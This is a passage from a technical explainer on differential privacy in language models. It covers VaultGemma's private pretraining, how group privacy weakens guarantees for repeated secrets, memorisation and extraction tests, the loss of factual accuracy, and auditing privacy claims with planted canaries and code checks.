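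The experiment measured noise and accuracy, but did not test whether an attacker could recover the words. It also assumed a prior of 10⁻¹⁰, although many of these words would be much easier to guess from the rest of the abstract. To simulate training with more resources, the privacy calculation assumed a data set and batches ten times larger than the real ones. The models were therefore trained with less noise than the guarantee would require for the real data.

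The definition also lacks several protections of differential privacy. It treats the existence of each secret, and the list of records that contain it, as public. An attacker may therefore learn that a certain chat was in the training data and contained a card number. That may be acceptable for a company's own source code, but less so for a clinic's patient records. Protection varies between secrets, since the company sets a separate target for each one.

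Secrets missing from the list have no target. Ganesh and colleagues think that identifying secrets and the records that contain them is perhaps the hardest part of using the method. A bank could find most card numbers by searching for sixteen digits that satisfy the check-digit rule. A colleague's diagnosis that several people discuss in their own words would be much harder to find, and any e-mail the search missed would fall outside the guarantee.

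## VaultGemma, a language model pretrained with differential privacy

Nobody can list every secret in trillions of words of web text, so a developer who wants to protect those secrets has to protect all of the text in the same way. Google did this with VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter language model it released in September 2025. Most of the private models discussed so far were pretrained normally and then fine-tuned with DP-SGD. Google used DP-SGD for all of VaultGemma's pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns language from a huge, general collection of text.

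*VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that follows the design of Google's earlier Gemma 2 models. It uses the same training data, 13 trillion mostly English tokens from web pages, code and scientific articles. The privacy guarantee is ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens.

VaultGemma was the largest open model pretrained with differential privacy when it was released, and it probably still is. Noor and colleagues chose it as their privately pretrained model in November 2026, and the posts from March to October 2026 listed on Google Research's *Security, Privacy and Abuse Prevention* page include no successor.

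### How documents become records

Google prepared the data in two steps, and both affect what the guarantee covers. It first sampled documents, drawing from some sources more often than others because the sources differed in quality. It could draw the same document up to seven times, although for most sources it drew each document fewer than three times.

In the second step, packing, the software joined short documents and split long ones to make sequences of 1,024 tokens, because training is more efficient when all examples have the same length. One record may therefore contain five product reviews by different people, while a court judgment of 10,000 tokens fills about ten records.

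The guarantee applies to the sequences this process produces. Sinha and colleagues point out that if the software drew a document twice, the two resulting sequences count as separate records. The privacy accounting covers repeated use of one sequence in different training steps, but it does not treat two copies of a sequence as one record.

This unit suits long documents much less well than a short document that the software drew once, which a single sequence usually contains in full. If the court judgment mentions an account number on every page and the software drew the judgment seven times, the number appears in about seventy records.

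Packing also creates a gap in the privacy guarantee, similar to the one deduplication can create. Removing one document may shift where the text packed after it is cut, changing many sequences. A guarantee that starts after packing does not cover that effect.

### A card number in one sequence or in seven

Sinha and colleagues compare a training run with one in which a given sequence contributes nothing, so the limit for adding or removing a record applies: p₁ ≤ e^ε × p₀ + δ. For a random sixteen-digit number in one sequence, e^ε × p₀ is 7.4 × 10⁻¹⁶. δ is about 150,000 times larger, so the limit is 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, or about one in nine billion.

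With seven identical sequences, group privacy raises ε to 14. The δ terms add up to δ(e¹⁴ − 1)/(e² − 1), which is 2.1 × 10⁻⁵. The limit for the card number is then about one in 48,000. These are the limits for one guess at two kinds of secret:

| Sequences with the secret | ε for the group | δ for the group | Limit, random 16-digit number | Limit, four-digit PIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 7 × 10⁻⁴ |
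| 2 | 4 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.005 |
| 4 | 8 | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.30 |
| 7 | 14 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ | above 0.9999 |
| 10 | 20 | 0.008 | 0.008 | above 0.9999 |
| 13 | 26 | above 1 | none | none |

If the software drew a document seven times, a card number in it is still fairly safe, but a PIN has practically no guarantee. At thirteen or more sequences, the published figures no longer limit the chance of extracting any secret.

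The δ in the first row is again a floor set by how Google states the guarantee. Sinha and colleagues also publish the noise level (σ ≈ 0.614), the average batch size (about 518,000 sequences) and the number of steps (100,000), which allow a tighter calculation. Thirteen trillion tokens make about 12.7 billion sequences, so if all of them were available for training, an average sequence was used in about four steps. The Rényi divergence at order 7 for the whole run is then about 0.01. The leakage bound of Stock and colleagues gives a limit of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ for a card number in one sequence, thousands of times lower than δ. This calculation assumes ideal random batches, whereas Google's software trims batches that grow too large.

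### A million prompts and no memorised text

Sinha and colleagues also tested VaultGemma for memorised text directly. They took about a million samples from the training data, spread evenly over the sources, and gave the model the first 50 tokens of each. They counted a sample as exactly memorised if the model's next 50 tokens matched the sample's, and as approximately memorised if they were within an edit distance of 10%. They found no memorisation of either kind. Every Gemma model trained without differential privacy showed some, including those with the same design and data as VaultGemma.

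If the million samples were chosen at random, finding no memorized sequences among them would rule out a memorization rate above about three in a million, at 95% confidence. That limit would still allow about 38,000 memorized sequences in VaultGemma's training data.

#### Near matches and repeated sampling

Tests of this kind normally use greedy decoding, which Hayes and colleagues showed can miss memorised text. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) measured how much such tests miss in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*. In one example, they tested Meta's Llama 1 13B on a sentence from *The Great Gatsby*. The greedy continuation differs from the book only in its final punctuation and has a probability of 14.8%. The exact text has a probability of 14.3%, but together with near matches the total is at least 71.6%.

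Adding up the probabilities of all near matches is hard because there are so many. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a 50-token passage has over a trillion variants that differ in two tokens. Cooper and colleagues therefore track only 20 partial continuations at a time. At each step, their program extends each one with each of the 40 most probable next tokens, then keeps the 20 most probable results. At the end, it adds up the probabilities of the continuations it has found within five edits of the original, which gives a lower bound on the true total. The search takes about as much computation as drawing 20 samples, whereas a reliable estimate from sampling alone could require 100,000 samples.

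They applied the method to 10,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data of OLMo 2 32B, an open model trained without differential privacy. For sampling, they counted a passage as extractable if its probability was at least one in a thousand:

| | Greedy decoding | Repeated sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.61% | 1.42% |
| Up to five token edits | 1.62% | 2.57% |

The rates for newer Wikipedia text, which the model had not seen, stayed close to zero.

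An edit distance of 10% on 50 tokens is five edits, so if Sinha and colleagues counted in tokens, their test matches the lower left cell. Their test allowed for near matches but not repeated sampling. On OLMo 2, a test like theirs would have given 1.62% instead of 2.57%. Cooper and colleagues did not test a private model, so nobody knows what their method would find in VaultGemma.

The privacy guarantee limits what a sampling test could find. If a passage is so unusual that a model trained without it would never produce it, the group privacy calculation puts its average probability over training runs below one in a thousand unless it occurs in at least nine sequences. A sampling test would therefore be most useful for text repeated more often than that, such as licences and legal notices. Sinha and colleagues give one overall result without separating passages by how often they occur.

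Their test is also poorly suited to short secrets. VaultGemma's tokenizer splits numbers into single digits, so a card number takes sixteen tokens. If the model completed the number correctly but then continued with different text, the test would not count it, because at least 45 or so of the 50 tokens must match. Measuring the probability of the number itself, as Stock and colleagues did with lazy sampling, would detect such a case.

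### What the guarantee leaves out

Google built VaultGemma's tokenizer outside the private training run, without differential privacy, and uses the same one for other Gemma models and for Gemini. The tokenizer's vocabulary is a list of text fragments that were common in the data used to build it, and anyone who downloads the model can read it. The list might include a username that appeared often enough, but it can't include a card number, because the tokenizer splits numbers into individual digits. A string that occurred only once is very unlikely to be on the list.

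By design, the protection also doesn't cover information that many sequences contain. In a blog post also called *VaultGemma*, Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain that the model "essentially does not know" a fact that occurs in a single sequence, but can generally provide one that occurs in many.

The first half of this statement is right for facts that are hard to guess. For facts that are easier to guess, ε = 2 allows a sequence to have more influence than the wording suggests. If the model would have given an answer 10% of the time without training on the sequence, training on it could raise that to 74%. For a yes-or-no answer, the probability could rise from 50% to 93%. These are worst cases, and an ordinary sentence among 12.7 billion sequences probably has much less influence.

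The guarantee is also limited to the pretraining data. Google released VaultGemma only as a pretrained model, and its *vaultgemma 1b* model card suggests fine-tuning it on sensitive data, for example in healthcare or finance. Post-processing preserves differential privacy, so later training on other data can't weaken the protection of the pretraining text. But the new data has no protection unless the developer uses differential privacy again. When Noor and colleagues fine-tuned VaultGemma without it, they extracted 46% of the secrets that occurred fifty times.

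A secret can also appear in both the pretraining and fine-tuning data. If the same card number is in one pretraining sequence and in one record of a private fine-tuning run with ε = 5, the two guarantees combine to ε = 7.

#### Private fine-tuning of an ordinary model

Most developers who use differential privacy start with a model that somebody else pretrained without it and apply DP-SGD only when fine-tuning on their own data. The privacy guarantee then covers only that data. Sinha and colleagues argue that this can create a false sense of security. The original model may already have memorised personal details, private fine-tuning does not erase them, and an attacker who can download the parameters can search for them as many times as they like.

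The 568 Enron phone numbers that came out of a privately fine-tuned GPT-Neo may be an example, since that model had seen Enron e-mails in pretraining. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, and had it write on 250 subjects from Wikipedia articles in its original training data. Neither private nor ordinary fine-tuning significantly changed its accuracy on these subjects. Private fine-tuning thus seems to leave existing knowledge in place, which helps keep the model useful but means that memorised secrets probably stay as well.

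Developers still often apply differential privacy only during fine-tuning because private pretraining takes so much computation. According to *JAX-Privacy* (2026), which describes Google's software for private training, Google has privately fine-tuned models with several billion parameters, while the model the paper names as privately pretrained is VaultGemma, which has one billion. Private fine-tuning also covers the records a bank is responsible for if its only sensitive data is its own chat logs. Whether this protection is enough depends on how sensitive the pretraining data was.

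### Sequences, documents and users

Sinha and McKenna write that a privacy guarantee for each user would be better than one for each sequence when the data can be matched to users. This is possible with text from phone keyboards but rarely with web pages.

Google trains the language models in Gboard, its Android keyboard, on text from users' phones. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest system. Each phone encrypts its training data and uploads it once. Secure hardware on the server can decrypt the data only for programs that Google has published in advance, so outsiders can check how those programs add noise.

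The unit of privacy is the device, so the accounting depends on how many training rounds one device can take part in and how far apart those rounds are. In the older system, phones took part whenever they were charging and connected, and one phone could contribute up to eight times across 5,000 rounds, at least 561 rounds apart. The new system collects all the uploads before planning the schedule, so a device contributes at most three times, at least 1,822 rounds apart. The same level of privacy then requires much less noise.

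Daly and colleagues state their guarantee in terms of zero-concentrated differential privacy, where a single number ρ limits the Rényi divergence to at most ρα at every order α. In a live test with 3.5 million devices in each group, a model with ρ = 0.215 performed about as well on the main typing measures as the model then in use, which had ρ = 0.641.

This is the straight-line curve from the worked example of the leakage bound, so the same formula applies, with √ρ in place of the 2. For a random sixteen-digit number and ρ = 0.215, the limit is 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, whether the phone's owner typed the number once or two hundred times. At VaultGemma's δ, the guarantee corresponds to an ε of about 4.7. This is higher than VaultGemma's ε of 2, but the guarantee covers everything a device contributes instead of about a page and a half of text.

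The Gboard models are much smaller, with at most ten million parameters. A person with two phones counts as two devices. When k devices contain the same secret, ρ grows by a factor of k². For a company card number typed on ten employees' phones, ρ becomes 21.5 and the limit rises to about 13%.

#### Does text have a natural unit of privacy?

In *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?*, Brown, Lee and colleagues (2022) argue that no unit of privacy fits language, because people write to communicate and a secret rarely stays in one person's text. They find guarantees for single words or sentences mostly inadequate, since removing one sentence from the data seldom removes the private information in it. They consider the user a much better unit, and the one the inventors of differential privacy had in mind. But a user-level guarantee protects only what people wrote themselves.

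In one of their examples, taken from the Enron e-mails, an employee sends his wife's social security number to a colleague to arrange insurance. His wife wrote none of the e-mails, so deleting everything she wrote would leave her number in the data. In another, Alice tells Bob and Charlie about her divorce, and Bob later discusses it with Charlie. Deleting all of Alice's messages would leave Bob and Charlie's messages about the divorce. A larger privacy unit could include every conversation Alice took part in, but it would still exclude Bob's later exchange with Charlie.

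Brown and colleagues also question the idea that widely shared information is less sensitive. Group privacy gets weaker with every additional person who mentions a secret, but a secret can stay sensitive even when many people know it. More than 300 journalists discussed the Panama Papers, a leak of offshore financial records, for over a year before they published anything. VaultGemma has the same problem with facts that occur in many sequences. Its training process cannot distinguish the name of a capital city from a diagnosis that a dozen relatives discuss on a forum.

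User-level guarantees address part of this argument. Some secrets stay within one person's text, such as a search history or a password typed only on its owner's phone, and Brown and colleagues accept that differential privacy works for these. User-level guarantees also partly cover the insurance e-mail. If only the employee's messages contain the number, removing him as a user removes it, so the guarantee protects his wife even though she is not a user. The guarantee fails once the colleague copies the number into a form.

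For the remaining cases, Brown and colleagues describe an ideal in which the unit is the secret itself, wherever it appears, but they doubt that anyone could find the boundaries of every secret. The secret-level method of Ganesh and colleagues applies this ideal to secrets that a company can list. Brown and colleagues conclude that developers should train language models only on text that its authors meant for the public, a narrower category than text that anyone can find on the web.

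### The cost in knowledge

Differential privacy made VaultGemma considerably less capable. Sinha and colleagues compare it with Gemma 3 1B, an ordinary model of the same size, and with the largest version of GPT-2, from 2019:

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia questions) | 11.24 | 39.75 | 6.00 |
| HellaSwag (choosing the likeliest ending) | 39.09 | 61.04 | 47.91 |
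| ARC-E (easy science questions) | 51.78 | 71.34 | 51.10 |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 68.00 | 77.37 | 70.51 |

VaultGemma's developers describe its performance as roughly that of ordinary models from five years earlier. The largest drop from Gemma 3 is on TriviaQA, where a model must answer from memory and VaultGemma scores 72% lower. Its PIQA score is only 12% lower, but guessing between that test's two options already gives a score of 50. VaultGemma loses about a third of Gemma 3's above-chance points on PIQA and three-fifths on HellaSwag, so the decline is not limited to factual recall.

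Some of the gap exists because Gemma 3 is also a newer model with different training data. Private training also requires more computing. Sinha and McKenna report that it works best with a much smaller model and much larger batches than usual, because a large batch reduces the effect of the noise. Each of VaultGemma's 100,000 training steps processed about half a billion tokens.

#### A fact in one record looks like a secret

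The same inequality that protects card numbers also causes the loss of facts. Suppose one sequence gives the founding year of a small village school, and a model trained without that sequence would name the right year once in 10,000 attempts. At ε = 2, training on the sequence can raise this to at most about one in 1,350. At least five sequences would have to contain the fact for the model to answer correctly more than half the time. DP-SGD treats the school's founding year and a customer's PIN the same way, because it clips gradients and adds noise regardless of what the text means.

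The inequality gives only a minimum number of repetitions, and Ramesh and colleagues tested how many models need in practice. They trained GPT-2 on invented facts that it could not already know, of the form "the capital of X is Y". Each fact occurred between 1 and 60 times in every pass over the data, with five facts at each frequency, and training lasted 15 passes. Without noise, the model learned facts that occurred once per pass. At ε = 30, it needed 60 copies per pass. At ε = 13 and ε = 6, it learned none of the facts.

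As with the repeated canaries of Noor and colleagues, the noise prevented far more learning than group privacy requires.

A version of GPT-2 with random starting parameters did worse, needing 30 copies per pass at ε = 1,311 and learning nothing at stricter settings. (For the pretrained version at ε = 1,311, Ramesh and colleagues give the number as 7 in one place and 30 in another.) These results suggest that private pretraining reduces what a model learns more than private fine-tuning does. The numbers probably don't apply to VaultGemma, whose enormous batches dilute the noise much more. Even at ε = 2, VaultGemma answers more trivia questions than GPT-2.

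#### Wrong answers in place of missing ones

A model that has not learned a fact could leave it out, but it often writes something false instead. To measure this, Ramesh and colleagues gave models the titles of Wikipedia articles and had them write the text. A second language model split the text into single claims and checked each one against the real article. These are the average percentages of claims that the article supported:

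| Articles | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | Gemma 2 2B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI topics | 43.2 | 51.9 | 49.4 | 27.7 |
| Science topics | 39.5 | 50.4 | 50.3 | 39.1 |
| Random sample of older articles | 22.0 | 26.6 | 28.7 | 17.6 |

Gemma 2 2B is a useful comparison because it shares VaultGemma's training data, although it has twice as many parameters. In the science row, VaultGemma and GPT-2 did about equally well, even though the articles date from after 2020 and so were probably in VaultGemma's training data but can't have been in GPT-2's.

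Ramesh and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-J on 20,355 Wikipedia articles, with 512-token sequences as the unit of privacy. They chose GPT-J because its original training data ended in 2020, and included 124 articles on AI and 231 on science that appeared later:

| GPT-J | AI articles | Science articles |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 32.9 | 52.1 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 37.7 | 56.1 |
| Private, ε = 16 | 33.8 | 53.6 |
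| Private, ε = 8 | 31.6 | 53.5 |

Ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy by four or five points, and private fine-tuning raised it by less than two. At ε = 8, the model was no more accurate on AI than before it had seen the articles. These differences are small, and the difference between ordinary training and ε = 16 on the AI articles may be due to chance. The automatic checker also agreed only moderately with people about which claims the articles supported. But five graduate students rated some of the AI texts by hand and found the same pattern. Among the better texts, the articles supported 54% of the claims after ordinary fine-tuning and 32% after private fine-tuning at ε = 16.

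One likely cause is that the noise flattens the model's predictions. Ramesh and colleagues found that it took more tokens to cover 90% of the probability for the next word in the private models. They reproduced the effect in a very simple model that learned statements about who ate what and where. Adding noise to its word counts gave some probability to combinations that had never occurred, and the share of false statements rose with the amount of noise. This flattening helps protect a card number by spreading the model's probability over many wrong digits, but it can also lead the model to give a wrong answer about a medicine.

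Developers can make up for some of the loss by repeating the text they most want the model to learn. VaultGemma's data preparation has this effect when it draws a document up to seven times. Each extra copy of a document makes its facts easier to learn, but also weakens the protection of any private information in it, such as somebody's phone number, by the same factor.

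## Testing the guarantee with planted secrets

Every limit on extraction that uses ε depends on the reported value being right. A mistake in the training software can make the true value much higher than the reported one. Auditors look for such mistakes by planting canaries in the training data and attacking the trained model. If the attack works better than the reported ε allows, the reported value is too low.

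### From a detection rate to a lower bound on ε

Suppose an auditor trains 1,000 models with a canary and 1,000 without it, then runs a membership test on each. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of models trained with the canary that the test flags. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share it flags among the others. Differential privacy limits how far apart the two can be:

TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ

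Solving for ε gives a lower bound:

ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ)/FPR)

If the test flags 400 models in the first group and 10 in the second, the rates are 40% and 1%. If we ignore the tiny δ, these rates imply that ε is at least ln 40, or 3.7. But the rates are estimates, and at 95% confidence the true rates could be 37% and 1.8%, which lowers the bound to 3.0. The audit therefore rules out a claim of ε = 2, but not ε = 4 or any larger value.

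The number of models limits what an audit can prove. Even if the test classified all 2,000 models correctly, the lower bound on ε would be only 5.6. To refute a claim of ε = 8 this way, an auditor would need about 11,000 models of each kind.

Repeating the training many times is impractical for large language models, so auditors now often use a single training run with many canaries. *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026) traces this development. In the method that Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski published in 2023, the auditor inserts a random half of the canaries into the training data, and the attacker guesses which ones were inserted. *PrivacyGuard* (2025) explains how the guesses give a lower bound on ε. With δ = 0, each guess is right with probability at most e^ε/(e^ε + 1), which is 73% at ε = 1 and 98% at ε = 4. If 81 of 100 guesses are right, the auditor can conclude with 95% confidence that ε is at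 least about 1.

### Canaries that are easy to detect

A leaky model can look private if the canaries used to test it are hard to memorise. In *Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models*, Panda, Tang and colleagues (2025) therefore looked for canaries that models memorise easily. Each canary consisted of an opening and a secret, usually one token long. The most effective secrets were new tokens that the researchers added to the model's vocabulary and used only in the canaries, so the model could not learn from any other text when to predict them.

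They first tested ten models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families without differential privacy. On the smallest Qwen model, a simple loss test detected 49.6% of the new-token canaries and 4.2% of those with randomly chosen tokens, at a false positive rate of 1%.

For the private audits, they prepared 1,000 canaries, inserted half of them and fine-tuned with a claimed ε of 4. The attacker saw only the probabilities given by the final model and made 100 guesses. These are the lower bounds for the small GPT-2 model, averaged over two data sets and two ways of fine-tuning, at 95% confidence:

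| Secret token | Audited ε (claimed: 4) |
|---|---|
| New token | 0.97 |
| Token that rarely follows the one before it | 0.54 |
| One of the rarest tokens in the data | 0.49 |
| Token the model considers least likely | 0.23 |
| Random token | 0.09 |

Across six models, new tokens gave bounds between 0.40 and 1.29. The lowest came from a small Pythia model that had trained poorly.

With 100 guesses, this audit could not have refuted the claim of ε = 4. Panda and colleagues note that even a perfect score would prove only ε ≥ 2.99, at 99% confidence. Refuting the claim would take about 165 guesses, all correct. The result therefore measures how much leakage this attack can demonstrate, but it cannot confirm that the training software worked correctly.

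The audit's result also depends on using each canary many times in training, about 100 in this case. When training used each canary only about once, with the same ε, the audit gave a bound of 0. It also gave 0 when the model had to learn the whole text, as it would in pretraining, instead of just the secret token. A card number in a single chat may be in a similar position, so this kind of audit could easily miss its influence.

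A developer calculating how many bits a secret needs should use the proven ε, not the audited value, because a better attack could raise the audited value. To limit the risk from one guess to 1%, a secret needs 12.4 bits at a proven ε of 4. An audited value of 1 would give only 8.1 bits, which has no proof behind it. *UniAud* (2025) cites earlier audits of training at ε = 4 that measured about 1.3 when the attacker saw only the final model, and about 2.2 when the attacker saw more of the training.

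### Why an extraction audit needs unguessable canaries

An auditor can also test whether an attacker recovers the canary itself. Suppose the canaries are 100 random ten-digit numbers, each in one record, and the attacker makes one guess at each. With δ = 0, the chance of at least one correct guess is at most 100 × e^ε × 10⁻¹⁰, which is below 5% for any ε under 15.4, so recovering even one number would be strong evidence that ε is above 15.

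If the attacker could guess each canary 2% of the time without the model, the guarantee at ε = 4 would allow the attack to succeed up to 98% of the time, so almost any result would be consistent with the claim.

Che and colleagues derive a condition for extraction audits from this. A success rate refutes the claimed ε only if it exceeds the maximum the guarantee allows, which depends on how hard the canary is to guess. For a 10% success rate with one guess to refute ε = 4, the canary needs at least 9.09 bits of min-entropy. Guessing alone reproduced 32.1% of their Pythia-410m canaries below this threshold. An auditor who counted these correct guesses as leaks would have wrongly faulted a model from which the researchers extracted nothing.

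Above the threshold, guessing never succeeded, but with only 39 canaries the true rate could still be as high as 7.4%, at 95% confidence.

Membership audits avoid this problem because the attacker already knows the text of every canary. A coin flip decides whether each canary goes into the training data, and the attacker has to guess the outcome.

Text that is hard to guess can also be hard to memorise. Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* by fine-tuning Google's Gemma 3 12B on Enron e-mails, mostly without differential privacy. They generated the canaries with a version of the same model, using higher temperatures to make the text stranger. The strangest canaries were the easiest to detect in a membership test, but moderately unusual ones worked best for extraction, where the attacker had to complete the last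 ten tokens. In tests with DP-SGD, the generated canaries revealed leakage that other kinds did not.

Mitchell and colleagues corrected for guessing by planting 3,000 canaries, holding back another 3,000, and subtracting the number of held-back canaries the model completed from the number of planted ones it completed. This is a good way to measure memorisation, but it does not replace the entropy condition. A guarantee of ε = 4 allows a model to complete 98% of the planted canaries and 2% of the held-back ones, even though such a model has clearly memorised many of the planted canaries.

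They also audited synthetic text, which some organisations release instead of the model that wrote it. They had the fine-tuned model write 100,000 e-mails, trained a second model on those e-mails and attacked the second model. Withholding the original model made membership inference considerably harder, but the attack still reconstructed a significant number of endings when the original data contained ten copies of each canary.

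### Secrets that loss-based tests miss

Many membership tests use only the probabilities that a model assigns to a text's tokens in their original context. Che and colleagues prove that a secret can be fully recoverable even when every such test gives the same result as it would if the model had not been trained on the secret. The model outputs the secret only after an unrelated prompt, which these tests don't use.

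Their models, fine-tuned without differential privacy, came close to this extreme. For secrets of one or two tokens, the best of the standard tests detected between 8% and 23% at a false positive rate of 5%, while the unrelated prompt recovered all of them. Detection rose to at least 94% for secrets of sixteen tokens, because the model had learned how the later tokens follow the earlier ones in any context. Another attack compares the model with others trained with and without each secret. It needs more computation, but it separated secrets from unseen text perfectly at every length.

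Checks on deletion have the same weakness. Che and colleagues applied two standard methods for making a model forget a text, stopping once a check with the original prompt indicated success. The unrelated prompt still recovered the secret in at least 81% of attempts.

Differential privacy's limit on extraction covers every possible prompt, so it does not have this blind spot. But the limit applies to individual records, and in these experiments the secret reached the model through additional records that a data supplier had derived from the original.

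Suppose a supplier sees a card number in a customer's chat and adds a second record containing the number. Without the chat, the supplier would not have added that record, so the customer's participation changes two records, and the guarantee for the customer is 2ε. In one experiment, the supplier added twelve such records. At ε = 8, a secret would then need about 145 bits of randomness to keep the risk from one guess at 1%, far more than a card number has.

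This can happen without bad intent. A bank might automatically summarise each chat and add the summaries to the training data. The bank can restore the guarantee by treating each chat and its summary as one record.

Hiding a secret from loss-based tests requires more control over the training data. When Che and colleagues also trained on the original record, the tests detected it easily. Someone who can only add documents to another developer's data therefore can't hide a record this way if the developer also trains on that record.

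### Shuffled batches reported as random samples

The privacy accounting for DP-SGD assumes Poisson sampling, which selects each example independently and so produces batches of varying size. Much machine learning hardware and software needs batches of a fixed size. Chua, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable DP-SGD*, explain that developers therefore often shuffle the data, cut it into equal batches and report the ε for Poisson sampling anyway. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) finds that many large-scale systems still use shuffling.

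Shuffling can reveal more because every record appears exactly once in each pass and takes another record's place in its batch. In the worst case, all the other records push the model in the same direction, so the batch missing one of those pushes stands out, and the attacker knows which batch to check for the target record.

Annamalai, Balle and colleagues (2024), in *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle*, measured the effect for 101 published training settings. They simulated the noisy sums for a worst-case data set instead of training the models again, and found more leakage than the reported ε allows in about two-thirds of the settings. The language-model settings came from work by Li and co-authors, who do not mention shuffling but whose code uses it. Here is the largest gap for each data set, with the extra bits a secret would need to keep the same limit:

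| Fine-tuning data | Reported ε | True ε, at least | Extra bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 3.00 | 9.80 | 9.8 |
| QNLI (questions and answers) | 3.00 | 10.60 | 11.0 |
| Persona-Chat (conversations) | 2.99 | 11.08 | 11.7 |
| MNLI (sentence inference) | 3.00 | 12.73 | 14.0 |

Each unit of ε adds 1.44 bits to the randomness a secret needs, so the gap of 9.73 between the reported and audited ε on MNLI adds 14 bits. To keep the risk from a single guess at 1%, a secret needs 25.0 bits instead of 11.0. A random four-digit PIN (13.3 bits) and a random seven-digit number (23.3 bits) meet the requirement at the reported ε but not at the audited one. A random ten-digit number (33 bits) meets it at both.

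The true ε could be higher still, because an audit gives only a lower bound. Chua and colleagues give the exact guarantee for batches in a fixed order that the attacker knows. Shuffling the batches can't weaken this guarantee, so it is also a valid upper limit on ε for shuffled data. For the MNLI settings, with 50 passes and σ = 0.73, the limit is ε ≈ 87 at δ = 10⁻⁵. Under the same settings, the upper limit on the chance of extracting a random sixteen-digit number is 93%. The actual chance is probably much lower, but this simple calculation does not prove it.

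Real attackers are also much weaker than the one in these audits, who controls every record's gradient and sees every update. When Annamalai and colleagues trained small models and let the attacker control only the target's gradient, the audited ε stayed below the reported value. When the attacker controlled one more gradient in each batch, the audited ε for an image classifier with a reported ε of 1 was 3.46 with batches of 100 and 0.96 with batches of 1,000.

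Shuffling the data incorrectly is worse. At a reported ε of 0.1, full shuffling gave an audited value of 0.09. Shuffling only within blocks of 1,000 records raised it to 0.29, and forming the batches first and then shuffling their order raised it to 1.00. Annamalai and colleagues found the second mistake in about 2.6% of the relevant public code files, although that code was for ordinary, non-private training.

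Developers can avoid the problem by sampling batches the way the privacy accounting assumes. Chua and colleagues built a system that does this for very large data sets. It pads small batches, trims the rare oversized ones and includes the trimming in the accounting. VaultGemma's training used a similar approach. At the same noise level, models trained this way were about as accurate as those trained on shuffled batches.

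### Coding errors and uncounted training runs

Swapping two steps in DP-SGD can remove nearly all the protection. *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (2025) examines a variant that divides each gradient by the batch size before clipping instead of afterwards. With batches of 1,024, the correct order limits one record's contribution to C/1,024, and the developer sets the noise for that limit. In the wrong order, a very large gradient can contribute the full C, which is 1,024 times that limit. An audit detected the error at every privacy level tested, while an older auditing method missed it when the claimed ε was large.

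Attacks like these show that something is wrong but not where. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (Cebere, Erb and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that inspects the software's internal steps instead. It runs a program on two neighbouring data sets with identical random choices and checks whether any value changes by more than the program's assumed limit. The tool found 13 privacy violations in 12 open-source libraries, most of which handle tables and statistics. There may be more, because the researchers stopped checking each program at the first error.

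One of the violations was in Opacus, a common library for DP-SGD. Opacus calculates the expected batch size from the exact number of records, which is private information if neighbouring data sets differ by one record. This matters mainly for small data sets. Another program, which generates synthetic data, made two private calculations on the same column, each with a privacy loss of ε, but recorded only one, so the true loss was 2ε.

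Tuning can cause the same kind of error on a larger scale. Developers often train several models on private data with different settings and release the best one. Each run uses the data again, and so does the comparison if it relies on private test records. Reporting only the winning run's ε omits the privacy loss from the other runs and from any such comparison.

If one record can shift the result of a training run by at most 1.35 standard deviations of its Gaussian noise (μ = 1.35), the chance of extracting a random card number is at most 3 × 10⁻¹². If a developer trains twenty such models on the same data, μ grows by a factor of √20, to 6.0, and the limit for all twenty together rises to about 1.4%. Choosing one of them with public test data is post-processing, so the same limit covers the released model. The actual risk is probably far lower, because the attacker sees only one model,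 but the developer can't claim the original limit without a proof that accounts for the selection. Tuning on public data, rather than training repeatedly on the private data, avoids this increase.

### What passing or failing means for a rare secret

A failed audit shows that the claimed ε is wrong, but not that an attacker can recover rare secrets. If the true ε in the MNLI example were exactly 12.73 with δ = 0, the chance of extracting a random card number would still be at most about 3 × 10⁻¹¹. But the developer can't rely on that figure, because the audit sets no upper limit on ε. Until someone finds the cause of the failure and repeats the privacy calculation, nobody knows how many random bits a secret needs to be protected. Recovering a random canary that occurred only once is more serious, because it demonstrates extraction directly.

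A passed audit shows only that one attack on one set of canaries found no more leakage than the claimed limit allows. Mitchell and colleagues call low measured leakage necessary but often insufficient for considering a model private. The assurance that a card number is protected comes from the proof, and the audit helps check that the software does what the proof assumes. A pass is stronger evidence if the same audit detects leakage in a copy of the model trained without noise, and if it makes enough guesses that it could have refuted the claimed ε.
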